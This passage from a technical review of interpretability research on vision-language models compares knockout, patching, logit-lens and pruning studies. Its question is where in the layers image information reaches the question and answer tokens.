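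The early dip could also be partly a side effect of the method. Attention to image tokens is highest in the first few layers, so knockout there rescales the remaining weights the most. Yin, Si and Wang, in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, describe a block that should avoid this problem because it zeroes the attention weights after the softmax. They cut the connection from image tokens to the user's instruction in LLaVA-1.5-7b, on school science questions (ScienceQA) and questions that need outside knowledge (A-OKVQA). Cutting it in the first five layers changed the model's predictions markedly, while cutting it in the last five had much less effect, as did cutting the connection from image tokens to randomly chosen tokens. The early transfer is therefore probably real, but this test covers only the two ends of the model, so it cannot show whether another transfer happens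 near layer 10.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a few unusual image tokens could explain their result. The encoder produces very long vectors for some patches, and earlier work had linked these vectors to global information about the picture. When they excluded these patches, an average of 3.3 of the 576 in each image, the curves stayed much the same.

The other three models show the same order, with some differences. The early dip is noticeably smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7b than in the 13b version. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b has only one visible dip, but the patches outside the objects still matter more in lower layers, and the objects' own patches matter more in the layers that follow. Zhang and colleagues count this as two stages too, but it could equally be a single gradual transfer whose focus shifts.

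### From the question's words to the answer

The words of the question do not all receive the same image information. In "wood or metal" questions, much of the image information that arrives near layer 10 goes to the correct option and hardly any to the wrong one. In questions about left and right, most of it goes to other words. Zhang and colleagues suggest that how the model attends to the image may vary with the type of question.

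The last position then takes information from the question in the middle layers. Blocking its attention to the wrong option makes the answer more likely, since this removes an alternative. Blocking its attention to the correct option makes the answer less likely in ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, but has little effect in ChooseRel. Zhang and colleagues suggest that word order may explain the difference. In ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, the options come at the end of the question, where the causal mask lets them attend to everything before them, whereas in ChooseRel, "right" and "left" come in the middle. Blocking the last position from attending to itself makes almost no difference.

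Zhang and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last position to see when the answer appears. Around the middle of LLaVA-1.5-13b, the probability of the lower-case answer ("wood") rises from almost zero to between 20% and 70%, depending on the question type. After about layer 20, the capitalised form ("Wood") gradually replaces the lower-case one. They describe this as the model determining the answer's meaning first and its form afterwards.

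The lower-case stage may depend on how a model formats its answers, since Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b skips it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this model first generates a line break, which may prepare it for a capital letter. The answer's timing is more informative than its capitalization. In LLaVA-1.5-13b, the answer becomes readable shortly after image information reaches the question, which fits the knockout results. However, the answer could be present earlier in a form that the logit lens does not detect.

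Some of this sequence probably comes from the language model LLaVA was built on. Zhang and colleagues gave that model, Vicuna-1.5-13b, detailed captions in place of the pictures. Information from the question again reached the last position mainly in the middle layers. But information from the captions also reached it directly in lower layers, which hardly happened with image tokens.

### Image tokens in the later layers

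In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found signs that image tokens still have a role after about layer 10, even if most of the image information needed has reached the question by then. They first tested which image tokens hold the information about an object. They selected 4,318 photographs with a small object that LLaVA-1.5-7b recognised, but no longer recognised once noise covered it. They then replaced chosen image tokens at the language model's input with an average token computed from 50,000 other pictures.

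Replacing the object's own tokens, about 13 on average, had a considerable effect, and replacing the ring of tokens around them as well had a much larger one. With these 33 or so tokens replaced, the model stopped mentioning the object in 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, changed its answer on 51% of yes/no questions, and failed on 87% of open questions such as "What is on the bed?". Replacing 40 random tokens had almost no effect, and replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient method ranked as most important had less effect than replacing the object and its surroundings. These results show where in the picture the information is, but not at which layer the model reads it, because the replacement happens before the first layer.

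Neo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the image tokens. In the late layers, these tokens often decode to words that fit the image. The tokens of a patterned sweater, for example, decoded to "diam", presumably the start of "diamond", and "cross". Across 170 pictures with large objects, 23.7% of the object's tokens decoded to its name in the best layer for each picture. That layer was on average number 25.7 of 33, counting the input as a layer. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a model from outside the LLaVA family, the share was 6.5% and the best layer was on average number 25.1 of 29. Both shares are somewhat too high because the best layer was chosen separately for each picture.

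These readings are surprising because LLaVA isn't trained to predict words at image positions. But a patch that decodes to "sweater" in layer 26 isn't necessarily contributing to the answer at that layer. The layers that turn text vectors into word predictions also process the image positions, so the word-like vectors may be a by-product.

Neo and colleagues therefore added a knockout experiment on 100 questions. They supplied the start of the answer, "It is a", and blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. The table gives the remaining performance, where 1.00 means no change.

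| Layers blocked | Object and neighbours | All other image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

The surroundings matter in earlier layers than the object does, as Zhang and colleagues also found, but here the object information moves in the second half of the model. The two experiments block different connections, so both results can be true. Object information may move from the image to the question tokens near layer 10, and again from the image to the last position near layer 20. Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the last position from the image made little difference on GQA questions, so the importance of this later transfer seems to depend on the task. With only 100 questions, the gap between 0.82 and 0.89 is about seven questions, too few to say that layers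 15 to 24 matter more than layers 21 to 31. LLaVA-Phi-3 gave a similar curve.

### Exchange between image tokens

Image tokens can also attend to one another. Basu and colleagues (2024) suggested that LLaVA might gather a summary of the picture in its last few image tokens. Neo and colleagues blocked the bottom row of image tokens from attending to the other image tokens and found no change, whichever range of layers they blocked, so the model doesn't depend on such a summary to answer their object questions.

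Yin and colleagues nevertheless argue that exchange between image tokens becomes the main flow of visual information in deeper layers. They first estimated the importance of each attention connection in layer $\ell$ by

$$I_\ell=\left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right| ,$$

where $A_{h,\ell}$ holds the attention weights of head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the answer. A connection scores high if its weight is large and a small change in that weight would change the loss. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, connections from image tokens to the instruction scored higher in layers 1 to 3, and connections between image tokens scored higher in layers 8 to 16.

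They then tested the contrast by intervention in LLaVA-1.5-13b. At regular steps through the model they blocked each kind of connection and compared the resulting errors:

$$D_\ell=\log\frac{E_{\text{image to image},\,\ell}}{E_{\text{image to instruction},\,\ell}} .$$

This log ratio was about −0.5 in the shallow layers and approached 1.2 in the deep ones. If the logarithm is natural, blocking the exchange between image tokens did about 0.6 times as much damage as the other block in the shallow layers and up to 3.3 times as much in the deep ones.

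$D_\ell$ is a ratio, so it can rise because its denominator shrinks. If blocking the image from the instruction hardly matters in layer 30, even a trivial effect from blocking exchange between image tokens gives a large $D_\ell$. The rise therefore doesn't show that this exchange becomes important in absolute terms. Exchange in layer 20 can affect the answer only if some text position reads an image token in a later layer. So if blocking the exchange at that depth has a real effect, text positions must still be reading the image after that, as the knockout results of Neo and colleagues also suggest. The exchange cannot be a search for what the question asks about, because the causal mask stops image tokens from attending to the question.

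### Low attention and pruned tokens

Two papers from 2024 seem to suggest that image information reaches the text only in the early layers, which would contradict all the evidence of late reading. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) observed that attention to image tokens is extremely inefficient in the deep layers of popular models. It introduced FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they receive and discards the lowest. The recommended setting for LLaVA-1.5-7b removes half of them after layer 2. *From Redundancy to Relevance* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2024) found that image tokens receive less than 2% of the answer's attention after the third layer.

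Zhang, Quan and colleagues checked this by removing every image token from a chosen layer onwards and finding the layer at which the removal no longer lowers performance, which they call the information flow cliff. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, which has 32 layers, the cliff came at about layer 12 for ScienceQA and layer 18 for TextVQA, which asks about writing in the picture. For POPE, which asks whether an object is present, they give both layer 22 and layer 24, and for captions about layer 30. So on POPE, the model depends on image tokens for roughly another twenty layers after their share of attention has dropped below 2%.

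One reason so little attention can matter is that the 2% is an average over heads. In a layer with 32 heads, one head could place 60% of its attention on the image while the others place none there, and the average would be 1.9%. That one head may be enough for a task.

Attention weights also don't measure the size of what a head moves. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.02 to an image token whose output would have length 10 at full weight, and 0.98 to an uninformative token whose output would have length 0.1. The image token contributes 0.2 and the other token 0.098, so the image token contributes about twice as much with only 2% of the attention. Something similar is plausible in LLaVA, where Zhang, Quan and colleagues found that the system prompt receives the most attention but carries the least information about the question.

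Their figure also covers only attention from the answer. The question tokens can still take in image information in layers where the answer barely attends to the image, and according to Zhang and colleagues' measurements, they do so until at least about layer 10 in the 13b model.

Pruning tests whether the remaining tokens are enough. If the bus covers 40 patches and FastV keeps 20 of them, the model can probably still tell that the bus is red. That would show that the patches are redundant, but not whether later layers read the remaining 20. The text positions also keep any image information they took up in the first two layers, before the pruning.

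Yin and colleagues pruned image tokens in the shallow layers of LLaVA-1.5-7b by two different rules, using the same amount of compute for each. Without pruning, the model scored 67.9 on ScienceQA. It scored 68.3 when they kept the tokens that received the most attention from the instruction, and 62.4 when they chose tokens by the attention between image tokens. This difference indicates that image tokens still matter after the layers where they were pruned.

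Pruning can also lower scores. In tests by Yin and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, FastV lowered LLaVA-1.5-7b's score from 86.4 to 84.9 on POPE and from 65.7 to 62.4 on a set of open-ended questions. Qwen-VL's score on TextVQA fell from 60.8 to 58.3. Their own method keeps half the tokens after layer 2 and an eighth after layer 8, and its scores on short questions are close to the original model's. For captions and open-ended answers, they moved the second cut to layer 15 so that the model could use more of the image.

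Removing all the image tokens is a more direct test of whether late layers use them than removing only some. Zhang and colleagues did this in the last 20 layers of LLaVA-v1.6-13b and found that accuracy held up on their six question types, while the model ran about 40% faster. For questions with one-word answers, the model seems to need image tokens only in the first half of its layers.

The reason for the differences between tasks is less clear. Zhang, Quan and colleagues propose that complex questions need more layers for reasoning, so the model has to finish using the image earlier. They acknowledge that some of their arguments are speculative. A simpler explanation for ScienceQA is that many of its questions, such as one asking for the capital of Nebraska, hardly need the image. The model still got 47.5% right with no image tokens, compared with 65.0% normally. A caption, by contrast,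 has to mention many things, and each new word may require more information from the image.

### Measuring information in each layer

A more recent study tries to measure what the image and question positions contain, layer by layer. Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, use partial information decomposition, which splits what two sources reveal about a target into four parts:

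$$I(X_V,X_L;Y)=R+U_V+U_L+S .$$

Here $X_V$ is the average of the vectors at the image positions, $X_L$ is the average at the question positions, and $Y$ is the target. The redundant part $R$ is the information about $Y$ that is available from either source alone. $U_V$ is available only from the image positions, and $U_L$ only from the question positions. The synergy $S$ is available only from both sources together. For example, if the question positions encode "the bus" and the image positions encode the colour of every vehicle, answering "red" requires both.

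The vectors have thousands of dimensions, too many to estimate the four parts directly, so Wu, Zhang and Zhou compressed the vectors, transformed them to roughly follow a normal distribution, and calculated the parts from correlations. They applied the method to LLaVA-1.5-7b and LLaVA-1.6-7b on the same six GQA question types, with at least 900 examples each.

Vision-unique information was highest at layer 0 or 1 in nearly every case and then declined. Language-unique information dipped around layers 13 to 15 on most question types, then rose steeply from about layer 19 in the older model and layer 18 in the newer one. In the final layer of LLaVA-1.5-7b, language-unique information made up about 82% of the total. Wu, Zhang and Zhou take this as a sign that the model translates visual evidence into language representations and then reasons with those.

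To test the idea, they blocked the path from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7b. They predicted that vision-unique information would rise because it had become trapped, that synergy would rise because the model would have to combine the two sources less efficiently, and that the total would rise with it. These are the changes in the final layer:

| Question type | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total | Language-unique |
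|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseRel | +18.1% | +25.9% | +8.6% | +7.7% |
| LogicalObj | +7.7% | +9.8% | +4.1% | +3.8% |
| QueryAttr | 0% | +25.2% | +10.0% | +9.5% |
| CompareAttr | −86.3% | −1.2% | −0.7% | −0.4% |
| ChooseAttr | +6.0% | −5.0% | −2.1% | −3.3% |
| ChooseCat | +4.5% | −3.9% | −0.9% | −2.7% |

All three predictions hold only for ChooseRel and LogicalObj. Wu, Zhang and Zhou explain the other cases by the nature of the tasks, for example that redundant information gives the model alternative routes, but they did not specify such an explanation in advance for every task type. The −86.3% change looks large but is only from 0.08 to 0.01 bits.

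The last column is a bigger problem for their account. With the path cut in every layer, the question positions can contain practically nothing about the picture. If language-unique information were largely translated visual evidence, cutting the path should remove most of it. Instead, it fell by at most 3.3% and rose on three of the six types. Wu, Zhang and Zhou call this compensation, but the question positions would have almost no visual information to compensate with. The block may also not have worked as intended. Their equation has the same swapped indices as the one Zhang and colleagues print, and it would have no effect if implemented as written. Accuracy figures under the block would help settle this, but Wu, Zhang and Zhou don't report any.

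The quantities also raise doubts. Under the printed formula for redundancy, either $U_V$ or $U_L$ must always be zero, yet the tables show both above zero for most question types. A yes/no answer contains at most one bit, but the study reports 13.6 bits for LogicalObj. An appendix defines the target as the logit of the correct answer, which can contain more than one bit, but the figure would then describe the model's confidence rather than the answer. The abstract puts synergy below 2%, but the final-layer values for LLaVA-1.5-7b work out to roughly 2.5% to 11%. Wu, Zhang and Zhou themselves advise caution about the absolute values. The early peak of vision-unique information fits the knockout results, but the study adds little independent evidence about when the transfer happens.

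### The layers compared

Models differ in their number of layers, so the table also gives each position as a fraction of depth. Zhang and colleagues state layer numbers only for LLaVA-1.5-13b and show the other three models in plots.

| Source | Model | Task | What happens | Layers | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13b | Six GQA types | Question reads the whole image | 0–4 of 40 | 0–0.10 |
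| | | Six GQA types | Question reads the named objects | about 10 of 40 | 0.25 |
| | | Six GQA types | Answer readable at last position | about 20 of 40 | 0.50 |
| | LLaVA-v1.6-13b | Six GQA types | All image tokens removable | after 20 of 40 | 0.50 |
| Yin and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7b | ScienceQA, A-OKVQA | Image-to-instruction flow dominates | 1–3 of 32 | 0.03–0.09 |
| | | ScienceQA, A-OKVQA | Flow between image tokens dominates | 8–16 of 32 | 0.25–0.50 |
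| Neo and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7b | Naming objects | Last position reads the object | 15–24 of 32 | 0.47–0.75 |
| | LLaVA-1.5-7b | None (logit lens) | Image tokens most often decode to the object's name | 25.7 of 33 | 0.78 |
| | Qwen2-VL-2B | None (logit lens) | Image tokens most often decode to the object's name | 25.1 of 29 | 0.87 |
| *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* | LLaVA-1.5-7b | Several benchmarks | Half the image tokens removable | after 2 of 32 | 0.06 |
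| Zhang, Quan and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7b | ScienceQA | All image tokens removable | 12 of 32 | 0.38 |
| | | TextVQA | All image tokens removable | 18 of 32 | 0.56 |
| | | POPE | All image tokens removable | 22 or 24 of 32 | 0.69 or 0.75 |
| | | Captions | All image tokens removable | about 30 of 32 | 0.94 |
| Wu, Zhang and Zhou | LLaVA-1.5-7b | Six GQA types | Language-unique information rises steeply | from 19 of 32 | 0.59 |
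| | LLaVA-1.6-7b | Six GQA types | Language-unique information rises steeply | from 18 of 32 | 0.56 |

The fractions are approximate, especially for knockout, because its windows are wide. Across the studies, though, image information begins to reach the question tokens in the first tenth of the model's layers. For short answers about attributes and positions, the model appears to stop using the image tokens by the middle layers. It uses them for longer when recognising objects or writing captions. Naming a single layer where image information reaches the text would therefore be misleading, even for one model.

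It is uncertain whether newer models follow the same pattern. Zhang, Quan and colleagues also removed image tokens from the late layers of Qwen-VL, InternVL, Shikra and InstructBLIP, all from 2023 and 2024, and performance stayed level or improved slightly. But they chose the layer for each model so that the removal would do no harm, so the result shows only that such a layer exists. The evidence from Qwen2-VL-2B covers how image tokens decode, not when other tokens take information from them. Even the 2026 study by Wu, Zhang and Zhou used LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6. Applying the layer fractions to models such as Qwen3-VL or InternVL3 would be risky without repeating the knockout experiments, because the pattern already varies among LLaVA models. Llama3-LLaVA-NEXT-8b, which has the same image encoder as the others but a different language model, shows one dip where LLaVA-1.5-13b shows two.

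## Does the answer read the image directly or through the question's words?

Image information can reach the answer by two routes. On the direct route, the last position, or a word the model has already generated, attends to the image tokens. On the text-mediated route, the words of the question take up image information first, and the last position gets it from them. In knockout experiments on LLaVA-1.5, Zhang and colleagues found that blocking the last position from attending to the image did little harm on questions about attributes and relations, whereas Neo and colleagues found that a similar block hurt object naming. Patching experiments from 2026 suggest that these results differ because the route varies with the question, and because a model can often switch routes when an experimenter blocks the one it normally uses.

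### Describing a picture with attention blocked

In *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) studied long answers by giving InternVL2-76B, a large open model, 80 COCO photographs and the instruction "describe the image". After the first few layers, most of the attention from the generated words went to the instruction. Its tokens received over 60% of the attention overall, although they made up less than 5% of the sequence. This is surprising because the instruction is the same for every picture.

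The researchers then blocked attention in every layer, in three versions of the experiment. They cut off the generated words from the image tokens, or the instruction's tokens from the image tokens, or both. To score the result, they had a language model list the objects in the original description and in the new one. If $P$ is the share of objects in the new description that also appear in the original, and $R$ the share of original objects that survive, then

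$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If the original mentions ten objects and the new description mentions six, four of them from the original, then $P=0.67$, $R=0.4$ and $F_1=0.5$. In practice $F_1$ peaked at about 0.8, even when a knockout had hardly changed the description, because the language model did not always match objects consistently.

When the generated words could not attend to the image, the score was 0.4, about half the ceiling, but the descriptions still named prominent objects and got some basic spatial relations right. The instruction's tokens must therefore hold a usable summary of the picture. When only the instruction's tokens could not attend to the image, the score fell to zero, even though every generated word could still attend to the whole image.

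The 0.4 is easier to interpret than the zero. A model that had only lost access to the image could still sometimes be right by mentioning a person or a table, but Kaduri and colleagues report that the block that produced the zero disrupted the model's ability to write anything meaningful. They also divide the sequence into only image, query and generated tokens, so the last position of the prompt presumably counts as a query token. If so, the block also stopped the model from reading the image directly when it chose its first word.

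Kaduri and colleagues repeated the knockouts from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking from layer 40 of 80 barely lowered the scores in any version, and the scores rose steeply as the starting point moved from layer 20 to layer 40. Both routes therefore seem to carry most of their information between those layers. They conclude that the model gets the gist from the instruction's tokens and the details from the image. The evidence for the claim about details is weaker, because it relies partly on attention maps, in which the word for an object attends to the region that contains it.

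### Making the image and the question disagree

Knocking out a connection shows whether a model can work without it, but not whether the model normally uses it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) therefore relied mainly on activation patching in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They asked a model the same question about two pictures with different answers, then inserted vectors from the second run into the first. They did this separately for the image tokens, the words of the question and the last position.

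Their main model was Qwen3-VL-4B, and they used three tasks:

- *Recognition:* "What is the shape of the object in the image?"
- *Relations:* "Where is the circle in relation to the square?"
- *Localisation:* "Where is the circle in the image?"

Each task had 400 simple drawings of coloured shapes, in which the researchers could change one fact and keep everything else the same. With photographs, they swapped left and right by mirroring the picture. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that shared a question. They kept only the pairs where the model answered correctly both times.

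Their restoration score works like the measure that Palit and colleagues used for BLIP, but it tracks the second picture's answer. Let $p_{\text{first}}$ and $p_{\text{second}}$ be the probabilities of that answer in the two unpatched runs, and $p_\ell$ its probability in the first run after a patch in layer $\ell$. The score is

$$\text{RS}_\ell=\frac{p_\ell-p_{\text{first}}}{p_{\text{second}}-p_{\text{first}}},$$

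clipped to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the circle is to the left of the square in the first drawing and to the right in the second. The model gives "right" a probability of 0.02 for the first drawing and 0.92 for the second. If a patch raises the probability in the first run from 0.02 to 0.47, the score is 0.45/0.90, or 0.5. A score of 1 means that the inserted vectors moved the answer all the way to the second picture.

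The two routes produce different patterns of scores across layers. On the text-mediated route, patching the image tokens works only in early layers, before the relation has moved to the question's words. Patching the question's words works only in the middle layers, after they have received image information and before the last position has read them. On the direct route, patching the question's words never works, and patching the image tokens works until the last position has read those tokens.

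Salazar and colleagues also ran a coarser version that replaced the vectors of the question's words in every layer at once. The image tokens and the question's words then represented different pictures, so the answer showed which of the two sources the model used.

| Task | Pictures | Pairs | Follows the question's words | Follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Drawings | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
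| | Photographs | 61 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | Drawings | 200 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| | Photographs | 959 | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localisation | Drawings | 200 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| | Photographs | 1,770 | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The layer-by-layer scores agree with the table. For recognition, patching the question's words had no effect in any layer. For relations, the effect moved across the layers from the image tokens to the question's words and then to the last position. Patching three neighbouring layers at a time gave the same results. Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B also showed this pattern, although the 8B model followed the question's words on only 79.5% of the drawn relations.

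These percentages measure how often each source determines the answer when the two conflict. If the image tokens represent a circle and the question's words represent a star, 0% means that the model never answers "star". The question's words may still hold information about the shape, and they may contribute to the answer when both sources agree.

Localisation is the hardest case to interpret. Salazar and colleagues suggest that photographs contain other objects, so the model first has to find the right one, whereas a lone shape on a white background needs no search. This is plausible, but the photographs and drawings also differ in other ways. The mirrored photographs test only left and right, while the drawings also test top and bottom. On 184 of the 400 drawings, the model's first choice was "center", and its 100% accuracy comes from comparing only the four permitted answers. The model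 still took the direct route when the prompt listed those answers, so its tendency to answer "center" cannot fully explain the result. In LLaVA-1.5-7b, the researchers found text mediation for localisation on both drawings and photographs.

The form of the question also affects the route. When the prompt ended with "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle", recognition shifted towards the text-mediated route, and patching the question's words had a substantial effect in several middle layers. Rewording the question without listing answers did not change the route. Listed answers may provide words that the image information can move to. Zhang and colleagues had found that in "wood or metal" questions, much of this information went to the correct option. But a suitable word in the question is not enough on its own, since the model still took the direct route on drawings when asked "Where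 is the circle in the image?"

### A second route in reserve

To test what the question's words contain without competing information from the image, Salazar and colleagues replaced the picture with random noise and inserted the question's vectors from a normal run in every layer. Qwen3-VL-4B picked the right answer from the permitted options for every drawing in all three tasks. For photographs, it was right on 94.9% of relation questions, 95.8% of localisation questions and 81.9% of recognition questions. Recognition accuracy rose to 91.7% when they used a black picture instead of noise.

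The question's words therefore carry the identity of the object, although they don't affect the answer when the image tokens indicate a different object. It is less certain how much they carry about an object's position in drawings. The model always ranked the correct position above the other three, but its top choice overall was "center" for 399 of 400 drawings, and the restoration score was only 0.08.

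In knockouts on the same model, blocking the last position from reading the image in every layer changed accuracy by no more than 3.6 percentage points on any task, and raised it by 1.4 points for recognition in photographs. Blocking the question's words from reading the image lowered accuracy on photographs by 34.9 points for relations, 18.3 for localisation and 2.7 for recognition. Taken alone, these results would suggest that the direct route from the image to the last position is dispensable on every task, but the patching experiments indicate that the model normally uses it for recognition. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model switches to the question's words when the direct route is blocked.

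This argument has a gap because the researchers' groups leave out special tokens, such as the markers that open and close a turn in the conversation. The researchers neither patched nor blocked these tokens. They mention them as a possible reason why blocking the last position from the question's words did so little harm, at most 1.6 points. But the same tokens could explain the recognition results. If a marker after the question reads the image and the last position reads the marker, then neither patching the question's words nor blocking the last position from the image will have an effect, and the model would not need to switch routes. The layer-by-layer results do show that the information about the object stays in the image tokens until late and bypasses the question's words. Blocking the markers together with the last position would show whether the final step is direct.

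The results for LLaVA-1.5-7b fit the account less well. Salazar and colleagues report that patching gives the same overall pattern as in Qwen3-VL, with recognition on the direct route. Yet stopping the question's words from attending to the image lowered accuracy on drawn shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as the model's score without a picture. Stopping the last position from attending to the image lowered accuracy by 0.5 points. If the direct route carries recognition in this model, recognition should have survived the first intervention. Either the question's words are essential to LLaVA-1.5 in a way that patching does not reveal, or removing so much of their attention disturbs them enough to spoil the answer. The blocking result agrees with those of Zhang and colleagues on the same model family and resembles the collapse that Kaduri and colleagues saw in InternVL2.

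### The blue banana

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to rule out the text-mediated route. They showed models pictures of familiar objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked what colour the objects were. The models sometimes answered "yellow", and the researchers wanted to know whether the models had failed to register the blue or had registered it but answered from stored knowledge.

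They tested nine models with 100 pictures each. For each picture, they applied the logit lens at the last position to find the layer where the colour in the picture first overtakes the usual colour and stays ahead. On average, this layer was between 36% and 71% of the way through, depending on the model. Around this layer, they took vectors from a run on an ordinary yellow banana, inserted them into the run on the blue one, and counted how often the answer changed from "blue" to "yellow".

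| Positions patched | Answers that changed from the pictured to the usual colour |
|---|---|
| All positions | 60–84% |
| Image tokens only | 51–84% |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% |
| Last position only | 0–1% |

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues conclude that text tokens provide no causal information about the decision, and that patching the last position, a standard method for text models, does not work for vision-language models. But Salazar and colleagues changed over 90% of answers about relations by patching text tokens. The two studies differ in the task, the layers patched and the kind of conflict, any of which could explain the different results.

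The task explains most of the difference. Naming the colour of one object is much closer to recognition than to comparing the positions of two objects. The studies agree on these simpler tasks, since Salazar and colleagues also found that patching the question's words changed almost nothing for recognition. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only colour questions, so their results cannot show that text tokens are irrelevant to other questions.

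The choice of layer probably matters less for the text tokens, because Salazar and colleagues saw no effect on recognition in any layer, but it determines the result for the last position. In the final layer, the vector at the last position alone determines the first word of the answer, so replacing it there must change the answer in any model. If replacing it halfway through has no effect, later layers have read the colour again from somewhere else, presumably the image tokens, and overwritten the inserted information. This is good evidence that the last position still needs the image after that layer, but not that the method fails.

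The kind of conflict cannot explain the low figure for text tokens. Salazar and colleagues set one picture against another, whereas here the picture of the blue banana also conflicts with the model's knowledge that bananas are yellow. That knowledge should make it easier to change the answer to "yellow" by inserting text tokens from the yellow banana's run into the blue banana's run, but the answer almost never changed.

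The conflict affects how to interpret the image patching results. "Yellow" is both the usual colour of a banana and the true colour of the banana in the inserted run, so a model that simply reports the colour in the new image tokens will answer "yellow" without consulting stored knowledge. The high rates therefore show where the colour information is at that depth, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model weighs a picture against its knowledge. The researchers also stress that no answer changed in the opposite direction, but nothing in the inserted vectors would have caused such a change.

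Two of the models show signs of a second copy of the colour outside the image tokens. In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching all positions changed 82 answers, patching only the image tokens changed 57, and patching only the text tokens changed none. In InternVL2-8B the figures were 63, 51 and 1. A second copy would explain the gap, because replacing one copy would leave the other intact, and some answers would change only when both were replaced. The three larger models, with 13, 26 and 72 billion parameters, had no such gap.

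The next table puts these results beside the earlier ones.

| Question | Model | Source | Evidence | Route it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, open question | Qwen3-VL-4B | Salazar and colleagues | Patching | Direct |
| Shape, options listed | Qwen3-VL-4B | Salazar and colleagues | Patching | Shift towards text-mediated |
| Colour of one object | Nine models | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Patching around one layer | Direct |
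| Naming an object in a photograph | LLaVA-1.5-7b | Neo and colleagues | Knockout | Partly direct |
| "Wood or metal?" | LLaVA-1.5-13b | Zhang and colleagues | Knockout | Text-mediated |
| Relation between two objects | Qwen3-VL-4B | Salazar and colleagues | Patching | Text-mediated |
| Position of a lone drawn shape | Qwen3-VL-4B | Salazar and colleagues | Patching | Direct |
| Position of an object in a photograph | Qwen3-VL-4B | Salazar and colleagues | Patching | Text-mediated |
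| Full description | InternVL2-76B | Kaduri and colleagues | Knockout | Both |

Salazar and colleagues propose that image tokens supply attributes, while the model compares objects and chooses between options in the text tokens. The table mostly fits this proposal, though its knockout rows are weaker evidence than its patching rows about how the model normally uses these tokens.

### Heads that let stored knowledge overrule the image

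In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) studied the attention heads at the last position that determine whether a model answers with the colour in the picture or the object's usual colour. They kept the picture fixed and changed the question. Given a picture of a blue strawberry, a model should answer "blue" to "What color is this strawberry here?" and "red" to "What color is a strawberry usually?". They tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, two of PaliGemma and one version of LLaVA-NeXT.

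The models did much worse on the second question. When shown an ordinary red strawberry, they gave the usual colour at least 91.7% of the time. When shown the recoloured picture, their accuracy fell to between 17.7% and 55.7%, because they tended to report the colour they could see. So in this setting the picture usually overrides stored knowledge, the reverse of the error that interested Nooralahzadeh and colleagues.

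Lietzow and colleagues then patched the last position between the two questions, in both directions. The answer changed over a span of 7 to 16 layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the model. Patching the last position therefore works well in vision-language models if the layer is late enough.

They repeated the patching for each head and selected those with unusually strong effects, 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads. The most important were the "promoting" heads, whose output, when patched into another run, moves the answer towards that of the original run. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had nine of them. They then zeroed all the promoting heads at once and counted how many answers switched to the competing colour.

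| Model | Switches when asked for the usual colour | Switches when asked for the pictured colour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 84.9% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.4% | 2.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 75.0% | 7.5% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 95.9% | 0.8% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 88.7% | 1.7% |

Without these heads, the models usually reported the colour in the picture even when the question asked for the typical colour. Lietzow and colleagues infer that the models follow the image by default, and that a few heads must override this default for the models to answer from knowledge.

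The heads appear to play two roles. In each model, a few late heads write the answer itself, placing the pictured colour among the 20 words they promote most strongly in over 80% of examples. Most of the other selected heads do not promote either colour directly, although removing the group changes the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call these routing heads. In Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their attention on the image when the question was about the picture, and shifted it to the text when the question was about the usual colour.

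The imbalance is large, but the way the researchers chose the heads may exaggerate it. They compared questions that say "here" with questions that say "usually", so they may have found the heads that carry out the instruction to ignore the picture. Removing those heads would not change answers about the picture. When the researchers instead chose heads by changing the picture and keeping the question, removing them switched between 1.8% and 40.6% of answers about the pictured colour. So in at least some models, reporting the pictured colour also depends on particular heads, though less than recalling the usual colour does. The main test also covers only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly, fewer than one in five for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

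Tests on a second set of pictures with other kinds of conflict, such as a snowplough clearing sand, identified the same heads. In these pictures, removing the promoting heads switched between 38% and 59% of the answers from knowledge, and between 4% and 14% of the answers about the picture. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable examples, and the difference was not statistically significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

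### A single token as the channel

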